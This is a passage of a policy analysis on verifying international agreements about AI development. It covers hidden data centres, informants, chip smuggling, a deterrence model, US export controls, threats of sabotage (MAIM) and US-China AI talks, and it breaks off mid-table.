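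Electricity records are of limited use for finding secret AI data centres. There may be 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw a steady load of that size. Inspectors would also need the rival's power companies to hand over the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking AI chips from factory to resale instead of searching for buildings.

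At declared sites, inspectors could rerun samples of the computing work or, if they still had doubts, watch the operator switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying an agreement and found that the proposals paid more attention to policing declared sites than to finding undeclared ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

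### Research and the people who do it

A secret project needs people as well as chips. In a June 2026 catalogue of 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research, Scher judges that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find one. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10–30% of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI researcher who informed on a government would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to the researcher's whole family. Scher and colleagues also count the technicians who install the cooling and the companies that sell the hardware as possible informants. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers of chips.

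The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows the risk of relying on informants. A defector exposed much of it, but only 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, and a similar delay would be far too long for AI.

Inspectors could instead question researchers regularly. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at a plant, and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded such an inspection. A government that suspected a secret AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to make a formal accusation it couldn't yet prove.

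Known AI companies are easier to watch. Scher suggests full-time auditors, like the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear plant since 1978. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored chips for undeclared methods. A secret team that found a better algorithm could not run it on a large commercial cluster without revealing it, but the team would not need a commercial cluster if it had a large enough hidden one.

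Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its previous level once governments made such research a crime, but calls this speculative. The estimate applies better to companies and academics than to a government's own project.

All these methods become less useful as AI takes over the research. A secret project today needs scarce experts, any of whom might reveal it, but a project whose researchers were AI systems would need only chips and a few people to maintain them. For this reason, Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban.

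### Smuggled chips, better algorithms and scattered training

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of the country's AI compute. That is enough for 66 sites of the smallest size that satellites reliably detect.

The researchers reached the figure in two ways. They added up the cases in indictments and press reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each seemed to sell. The two estimates overlapped, but the combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from a guess that investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted chips, though the rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. The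 researchers based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

These smugglers were evading American export controls, and selling the chips is legal in China, so Beijing had little reason to stop them. A treaty would give it a reason, but smuggled chips leave no formal sales records, so American inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete.

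More efficient algorithms would make any hidden stock more useful. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or in about seven months at the fast end. A project could therefore become too small for satellites to detect in less time than governments usually take to negotiate a treaty. The estimates are too far apart to predict how often the parties would have to lower their limits.

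A cheat might also avoid needing a large site by using distributed training, which splits one run among many separate clusters, each of which might be small enough to escape monitoring. A million H100s in one place would be hard to hide because they would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. A hundred sites of 10,000 would be less conspicuous, and many existing data centres have enough power to host that many chips. However, the clusters must exchange a lot of data. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, but concedes that a competent state might disguise the traffic. AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing ways to reduce the communication that distributed training needs.

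### How much detection is enough

Inspectors will miss some violations, so the useful question is how often they must succeed. Gan answers it with a model, published in November 2026, of two countries that have paused AI development but continue to study safety. Each can comply or secretly advance. The numbers are one country's payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
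| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race and get 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme, and both again get 1.0. If the chance of discovery is *q*, a cheat can expect 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, which equals the 2.5 from complying when *q* is about 32%. In the earlier example, where restraint was worth 5 and a race 4, deterring a cheat required a 75% chance of discovery. A lower chance is enough here because a race is much worse than a pause.

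Gan then supposes that monitoring exposes a secret programme at random, at an average rate of *m* detections a month. The chance of no detection in a window of *w* months is *e* raised to the power −*mw*. Cheating stops being worthwhile once *mw* reaches ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, where 2.2 is how much better an unanswered breakout is than a race and 1.5 is how much better a pause is than a race. With a 12-month window, deterrence therefore requires 0.383/12, or 0.032 detections a month. At that rate, a secret programme would run for 31 months on average before anyone found it.

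Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of *m*, so each will pay for at most 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. That is just enough when the window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster.

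| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches the critical length at month 18.9. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a pause of five years.

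Small changes in the assumptions shift that date considerably. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If both countries also make a verifiable promise to do equal amounts of safety research, it lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

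Most of these numbers are assumptions. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, which determine the payoffs, and the cost of monitoring is also a choice. The six-month gap between the countries and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real inspectors would face false alarms and have evidence they could not reveal. The dates are therefore only illustrative. The conclusion that a fixed lead gives less time as chips accumulate is more reliable, because it requires only that more chips make research faster.

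The model also rests on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would fall behind for a time but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A breakout would then benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead for something, such as an attack.

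Monitoring can deter a breakout without reliably preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. A government that thought a single successful breakout would be fatal could reasonably reject an agreement that is stable in the model.

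*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a state cheating in secret must evade every method of detection, since one failure exposes it. This makes the 32% look more attainable, because three independent methods that each had only a 12% chance of finding a secret programme within the window would together have a 32% chance. But the methods might not be independent, because a closed military base could hide a programme from satellites, inspectors and informants at once.

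Deterrence also depends on the threat to respond, which weakens if racing is too dangerous. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating prefers to restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where an immediate race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than race, and the follower would know it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the window would be too short. Fear of catastrophe is the main reason to sign a pause, but it also makes the threat to punish cheating by racing less believable.

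### When the rivals are nearly equal

The follower in the main example needs 12 months to close a six-month gap because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's discoveries, and it has less to learn from them as it gets closer. It would catch up faster if it made more of its own progress. When the leader's discoveries account for only 41% of its progress, the window starts at 7.6 months and the agreement lasts until month 2.5.

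A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months. This raises the monitoring needed by a factor of about 2.7, to 0.087 findings a month, well above the 0.056 that the parties would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for up to 0.111, and the agreement could begin. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most to near-peers, because it can determine whether they have an agreement at all.

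If the two countries had equally capable AI, whichever cheated would be ahead at once. If even the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. If a decisive lead had to equal the first 12 months of full-speed progress, an agreement could last until month 12.4, but if the first six months' worth were enough, no agreement could start.

China's lag behind the United States is close to the minimum at which an agreement could start. Gan calculates that a follower that learned nothing from the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months behind with equal compute, or 4.9 months behind with a quarter as much. By the estimates given earlier, China had about a fifth of America's compute in 2025 and was three to seven months behind in models. Even if those figures still held when a pause began, they would not settle whether it could work, because that would also depend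 heavily on how much Chinese progress derives from American discoveries, which nobody has measured well.

### Days instead of months

Some researchers think the window could be much shorter than Gan's. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that Plan A would restrain software while letting the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might be too late.

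Gan's windows are longer partly because the model assumes that extra chips are less useful, with a fourfold increase in research compute only doubling the speed of progress, and that the follower's research starts slowly. AI companies have not settled how AI research responds to compute, even for their own laboratories.

Forethought proposes to stop building chips and data centres and let software improve slowly instead. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. But better algorithms, unlike chips in a guarded building, could leak to hidden projects. Largely for that reason, Plan A lets compute grow. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether they feared a sudden breakout from known data centres more than a slow one from hidden ones. Forethought prefers to start with a freeze because governments could easily reverse it, whereas they would find it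 much harder to dismantle thousands of valuable data centres after discovering that they could not monitor them quickly enough.

Forethought worries even more that a government might find proof of cheating and do nothing. A severe response would immediately hurt the government's own economy, and the decision might fall to a president who had not signed the agreement and did not share the fear behind it. Hesitating for a few days would then do as much harm as detecting the cheating a few days late.

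### Are governments losing the means to check?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argued in August 2026 that governments may be losing the ability to start monitoring whenever they choose. They would lose the most when someone trained a model dangerous enough to need controlling. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it could take only a few, so inspectors would then have to watch small clusters everywhere.

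Destroying the model would not solve the problem, because even a government that deleted every copy could not prove to its rival that it had done so. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

Barnett sorts 15 possible setbacks by how hard they would be to reverse. He rates better algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to undo, and the spread of chips to many owners and society's growing dependence on AI as difficult to undo. Governments could more easily reverse a refusal to accept inspectors. These ratings are his own judgements, and he doesn't say when the window will close. He argues that nobody would recognise the point of no return until after passing it, which is a reason to act early but also makes his claim hard to test.

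The evidence is mixed on whether states could detect a secret advance in time. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, which would make it easier to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect chip manufacturing to disperse in the next few years. Barnett replies that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. He is right if a certain number of chips is enough to train a dangerous model, however many others are tracked. Better algorithms keep lowering that number.

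He recommends five steps that would not themselves slow AI development:

- **Find existing chips.** Governments would identify stockpiles, act against smuggling and require new chips to report their location in order to work. They would also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- **Keep chip manufacturing concentrated.** They would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspection later.
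- **Develop monitoring equipment.** Researchers have prototypes for telling training from other work, but the equipment has to withstand attack by a state.
- **Watch AI capabilities.** Companies would have to report dangerous capabilities, accidents and chip stocks, and governments would protect whistleblowers.
- **Talk to rivals.** Washington and Beijing could tell each other where their main data centres are and what their unreleased models can do.

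The first step, tracking chips, is probably the most urgent. Until it begins, every shipment adds to the hidden stock that inspectors will later have to find. After that, the stock gradually shrinks as old chips wear out. Monitoring equipment also has a long lead time, and even a government that never signed a treaty would need it to enforce its own laws.

The second and fifth steps conflict. Barnett wants to keep chipmaking in a few countries so that inspectors have fewer factories to visit. But China is trying to build its own advanced chip industry and would see restrictions on equipment as an attempt to keep it behind. The United States would be asking China to cooperate on verification while denying it the machines that would end its dependence on foreign chips.

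## Export controls and threats of sabotage as alternatives to agreement

A government that doubts its rival would sign or keep an agreement can act without the rival's consent. It can withhold what the rival needs to build advanced AI, as the United States has tried to do to China since 2022. It could also threaten to disable any project that came too close to superintelligence, though this has so far only been proposed. Both strategies still depend on how the rival reacts.

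### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has loosened its export controls as well as tightened them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a recurring pattern in which officials set a performance limit and Nvidia designs a chip for China that falls just below it.

| Date | What Washington did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and the machines for making advanced chips | Nvidia made the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
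| Late 2023 | Restricted those as well | Nvidia made the H20 |
| 2024 | Restricted fast memory and more chipmaking machines, and blacklisted 140 more Chinese organisations | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| January 2025 | Announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | The Trump administration dropped it in May |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | In August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds |
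| January 2026 | Allowed sales of the H200, a better chip, case by case | Chinese companies ordered few |
| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of chips outside China | China threatened countermeasures |

In December 2025, President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) says that each chip must first go to the United States for testing, where the government collects a 25% import tariff. The H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in late November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

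Until that month, Chinese companies could often rent chips they could not import. The controls covered only shipping, so a data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia's best processors and sell time on them to customers in China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in South-East Asia and is suspected of diverting chips to China.

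The Commerce Department filed a rule to close this gap on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That equals about 760 H100s, each rated at about 15,800 units. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would reach the threshold of MIRI's proposed training ban in 38 days but would need 52 years to match Grok 4's training. The limit is low enough to stop a Chinese company from renting a frontier training run at one site, though it seems to leave room for smaller rentals from several unconnected operators.

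Operators that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because officials think chips sent there are likely to end up in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Bessent's department was therefore tightening controls on China while he led the AI talks with Beijing. The Bureau announced the rule on the day Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. The foreign ministry called it "typical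 economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

### What a longer lead could buy

Most supporters of the controls want the United States to stay ahead as an end in itself. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire told a congressional committee that restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines were critical to American leadership in AI.

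People who fear losing control of AI have another reason to want a lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a model without falling behind, but one that is a month ahead cannot. Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to race now and use part of the lead for safety later depends on the lead being long enough, and on a future president being willing to use it that way.

A lead might also bring bargaining power. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that America's adversaries would end up "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review quotes this line and argues that anyone who expects this outcome will be disappointed, because neither power would let the other reach AGI first without responding.

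Denying China chips might make a pause easier to police, because a secret breakout would take longer, as it does in Gan's model, and Washington could have more time to catch it. But it could also give Beijing more reason to cheat, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a state that expects to lose a race has more to gain from violating a pause.

### What the controls have achieved

China is much further behind the United States in compute than in models. The controls could explain this if they kept chips out and Chinese engineers learned to manage with fewer, but so could American companies' far higher spending on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had as much compute as it wanted. Anthropic supports the controls, so Clark was not a neutral source.

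DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to pass the 2022 limit, so its success is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks. The controls have had other gaps. The US blacklist applies to named firms, so Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers. US officials also signalled new rules in advance, which gave companies time to stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

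CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress towards constraining Chinese AI and have clearly sped up China's effort to make its own chips. Beijing had already set a goal in 2014 of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, so it would have built factories anyway. The controls added urgency and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer count on Nvidia.

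Accounts differ on how far those factories have come. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind. In February, when two committee chairmen demanded tighter curbs on chipmaking machines, Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* reported that China appeared to be making breakthroughs that Washington had long tried to block. Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips China would otherwise have bought and what its laboratories would have built with them, neither of which can be observed.

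### What the controls cost a future agreement

The controls have given Washington bargaining power, but it has mostly used it on trade. In July 2025 it dropped licence requirements for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. The 15% share of H20 sales and the 25% tariff on the H200 followed. None of these deals limited AI. The magnet dispute also showed that Beijing could withhold exports.

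The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines were excluded from the September 2026 talks on AI between the United States and China, although Beijing had wanted to reopen that subject more consistently than any other (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). One reason to exclude the controls is that former officials object to trading national security decisions for concessions. Another is that an argument about chips might have used up all the time. But the exclusion meant that Washington was asking for cooperation without offering what Beijing most wanted in return.

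The United States and China opened AI talks while the export controls were in force, and Xi met Trump in the same week as the November rule. The Cairo Review therefore goes too far when it argues that the controls rule out any international system for AI safety because no such system can work without China. Resentment of the controls could still matter more in talks about inspection than in talks about exchanging alerts.

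The clearest drawback of export controls is that they could make verification harder by pushing China to make its own chips. Verification is easiest while one Taiwanese company makes almost all advanced processors. Inspectors could not count chips that China made for itself unless Beijing let them into its factories.

Refusing to sell China chips gives it a reason to build its own factories, while withholding chipmaking machines makes those factories harder to build. A future inspector would probably prefer the United States to sell finished chips, record where each one went and withhold the machines. The H200 policy comes fairly close, since an American laboratory handles every chip and could note its serial number. But the policy would also give China more compute, which the controls are supposed to prevent, and it works only if Chinese companies buy the chips, which they mostly haven't.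 Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington approved its sale.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (March 2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Any state that sought dominance could expect the others to disable its AI project before it was complete, by means ranging from covert interference to open attack.

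The argument for threatening sabotage is that a rival that builds superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage if it controls the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Other states would have a motive to stop the project in either case, and a state that knew this might not begin. Hendrycks and colleagues also support export controls, which would operate alongside the threats.

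For a threat of sabotage to deter a rival, states must be able to detect and disrupt the rival's bid for dominance, and the rival must believe that they would disrupt it.

### Seeing a rival's bid

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could observe a rival's AI development well enough to know when to sabotage it. He imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is only preparing a national cloud service. An attack based on that mistake could start a needless war. Analysts could also miss a real attempt if it relied on a better algorithm instead of more chips. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though the company had published R1's predecessor a few weeks earlier.

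A spy who learns how advanced a rival's AI is may also learn how to build it. Spying therefore involves the same transparency–security trade-off as inspections, but without the rules that an inspection agreement would provide.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments should watch in particular for an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI with no human involvement. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. They point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

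A power cut is obvious to both sides, but a laboratory could hand its last few research tasks to AI without anyone outside noticing. Its chips would look the same from a satellite whether they were used for research or for serving customers. AI already writes most of the new code at companies such as MiniMax, so a foreign agency might have to distinguish 95% automation from 100%. The time to act may also shrink as the world's compute grows.

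### Disrupting it

Hendrycks and Khoja make a better case that frontier AI is vulnerable. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily underground. It relies on few suppliers, and most laboratories have lax security.

Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a modern AI industry has too many parts to sabotage, since neither Washington nor Beijing could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state could rebuild what it lost or move its training elsewhere. These objections count heavily against stopping a rival for good but less against delaying one, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off superintelligence for some years, until governments can set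 up something more reliable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could prevent a race, but warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. A dispute could then lead to an attack on a nuclear power's territory rather than damage to a computer system.

Even reliable sabotage might fail to deter. Mazarr's RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others pointed out that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping voluntarily. In the earlier payoffs, mutual restraint was worth 5 points and racing alone 8. If sabotage returns the racer to 5, racing is worth trying however likely sabotage is, because the racer risks nothing by trying. If sabotage leaves it with 3, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage passes 60%.

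Hendrycks and Khoja argue, in effect, that the lower figure is more realistic. A determined racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and would learn from each round of interference how far its rivals were prepared to go.

### Making the threat believable

A state that sees the danger and has the means to act might still hold back. The 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Threats of sabotage would become believable only if attitudes changed, because almost everyone now regards training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

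Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once officials understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. China's own nuclear programme is a closer case and suggests more caution. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking its facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action, then let China test its first bomb. They held back even though China, unlike today, could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

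Threatening sabotage could speed up the development it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that a state could block the attack if it reached superintelligence first, which would give it a reason to hurry. An article from the Lowy Institute describes a similar risk of pre-emption, in which a government launches an unfinished and unsafe AGI because it expects its rival to deploy first.

### How nuclear deterrence differs

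Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a response | A nuclear attack | A stage of AI research that governments would have to define |
| Warning | Radar and satellites detect missiles within minutes | Governments might notice late or never |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
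| Chance that it works | Very high, because enough weapons survive a first strike | Unknown |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually easy | Often hard |

Hendrycks and Khoja think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) should not be judged by this comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argue that MAIM involves pre-emption, so it doesn't require weapons that can survive a first strike, and that a state may fear sabotage even if it couldn't identify the saboteur.

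That answer deals with two of the rows but reveals a larger difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first. MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first, on the basis of uncertain intelligence about a rival's laboratories, so its design is unstable under the usual American definition of strategic stability. Mazarr and his colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

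Hendrycks and Khoja say that superintelligence itself would create the pressure to strike, even if no one had described striking as a strategy. If so, governments would do better to discuss the danger beforehand than to improvise. This is a stronger argument for discussing red lines than for threatening to enforce them.

### Rehearsing an intervention, or preparing to survive one

CNAS advises Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and also recommends diplomatic channels with Beijing. Running the exercise would not commit Washington to intervening, and might make intervention less likely, since players would have to say what evidence they would need before risking war. CNAS warns that AGI might not arrive at a distinct or observable moment. Beijing might also learn of the exercise and mistake it for a plan.

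Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence, keep investing in AI and make its infrastructure harder to disable, partly by hiding and dispersing it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. Mueller and Mazarr wrote the original RAND critique of MAIM with Rehman, so these proposals come from much the same group.

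Their approach fits the Cold War better than MAIM does, because a state that can survive an attack has less reason to panic. It also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single step brings dominance. But it would complicate arms control, because dispersed and hidden data centres are the hardest kind to inspect. Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay concentrated and exposed, which would make inspection easier but leave each side open to attack.

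### Whether either strategy prepares an agreement

MAIM is only partly an alternative to arms control. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend talks on red lines and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres. They compare this understanding to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which the superpowers stayed vulnerable to retaliation. Such understandings already count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition. Hendrycks and Khoja say that simpler versions of MAIM could do without treaties, but acknowledge that more stable ones include verification.

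Sabotage could also help enforce a pause. In Gan's model, a state that greatly fears catastrophe cannot credibly threaten to race as punishment for cheating. It might more credibly threaten to disable the cheating state's project. Doing so would not add to the risk of losing control of AI, but it would add to the risk of war.

Cold War build-ups sometimes preceded treaties. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Deployment began in 1983, and the 1987 INF Treaty removed those missiles and their Soviet counterparts. The United States had also begun work on a missile defence system before both sides limited such systems in 1972. But the American build-up to over 1,000 intercontinental missiles in the 1960s was not followed by a limit on such missiles until 1972, after the Soviets had caught up. The INF Treaty also owed much to Mikhail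 Gorbachev, who wanted a settlement that his predecessors had refused.

In the two cases that led to treaties, Washington was willing to give up or limit what worried Moscow. The equivalent today would be an offer to license more chips for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring. There would be a record of every such chip, and Beijing would get computing power that China cannot yet produce itself. But Washington kept chips out of the September talks, and the offer will be worth less to Beijing as China's own chip factories improve.

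## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

At talks in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to two confidence-building measures: a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington kept chips out of the talks. The two countries have also made statements of principle, which describe how governments ought to use AI but provide no way to check whether they do. They have not agreed on any limits on what either country can build.

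| Meeting | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI risks | Confidence-building measure |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement of principle |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI | Promise of a confidence-building measure |
| Washington, September 2026 | They set up a dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel | Confidence-building measures |
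| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Press reports of "minimum guardrails", and Bessent's account of an understanding about military decisions | Statements of principle, with no published text |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024), but they issued no joint text and never met again.

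The two delegations seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House and the State Department sent specialists in security and technology, who treated the talks as a way to manage risk. China's foreign ministry led its side and seemed to regard the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. A government with that aim gains something just by meeting, and it can suspend the meetings to show displeasure about something else.

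In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This comes closer to a limit than anything else the two countries have said about AI, because it rules out one use of the technology. But they didn't define "control". An officer who has four minutes to approve a launch recommended by an AI system is in control only in a formal sense. The statement also didn't cover the systems that warn of an attack or choose targets. It required no change in US policy, since the Pentagon had promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every such decision.

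Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached by then. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. The Asia Society blames this mainly on how Washington had staffed the channel. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks, given how fast AI was moving and how many incidents there had been.

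### How the talks resumed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry announced only that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

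Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman who said that the United States and China had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations. China Daily had already used nearly the same phrase about Geneva, so two different meetings have been described as the first.

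The talks on AI have therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who handled them in 2024 to the people who negotiate tariffs. This has some advantages, since Bessent is close to the president and the trade teams meet often. But a Treasury secretary has no responsibility for weapons or intelligence, and a quarrel about tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI.

### Two versions of the Washington agreement

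The United States and China each published an account of the September summit. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
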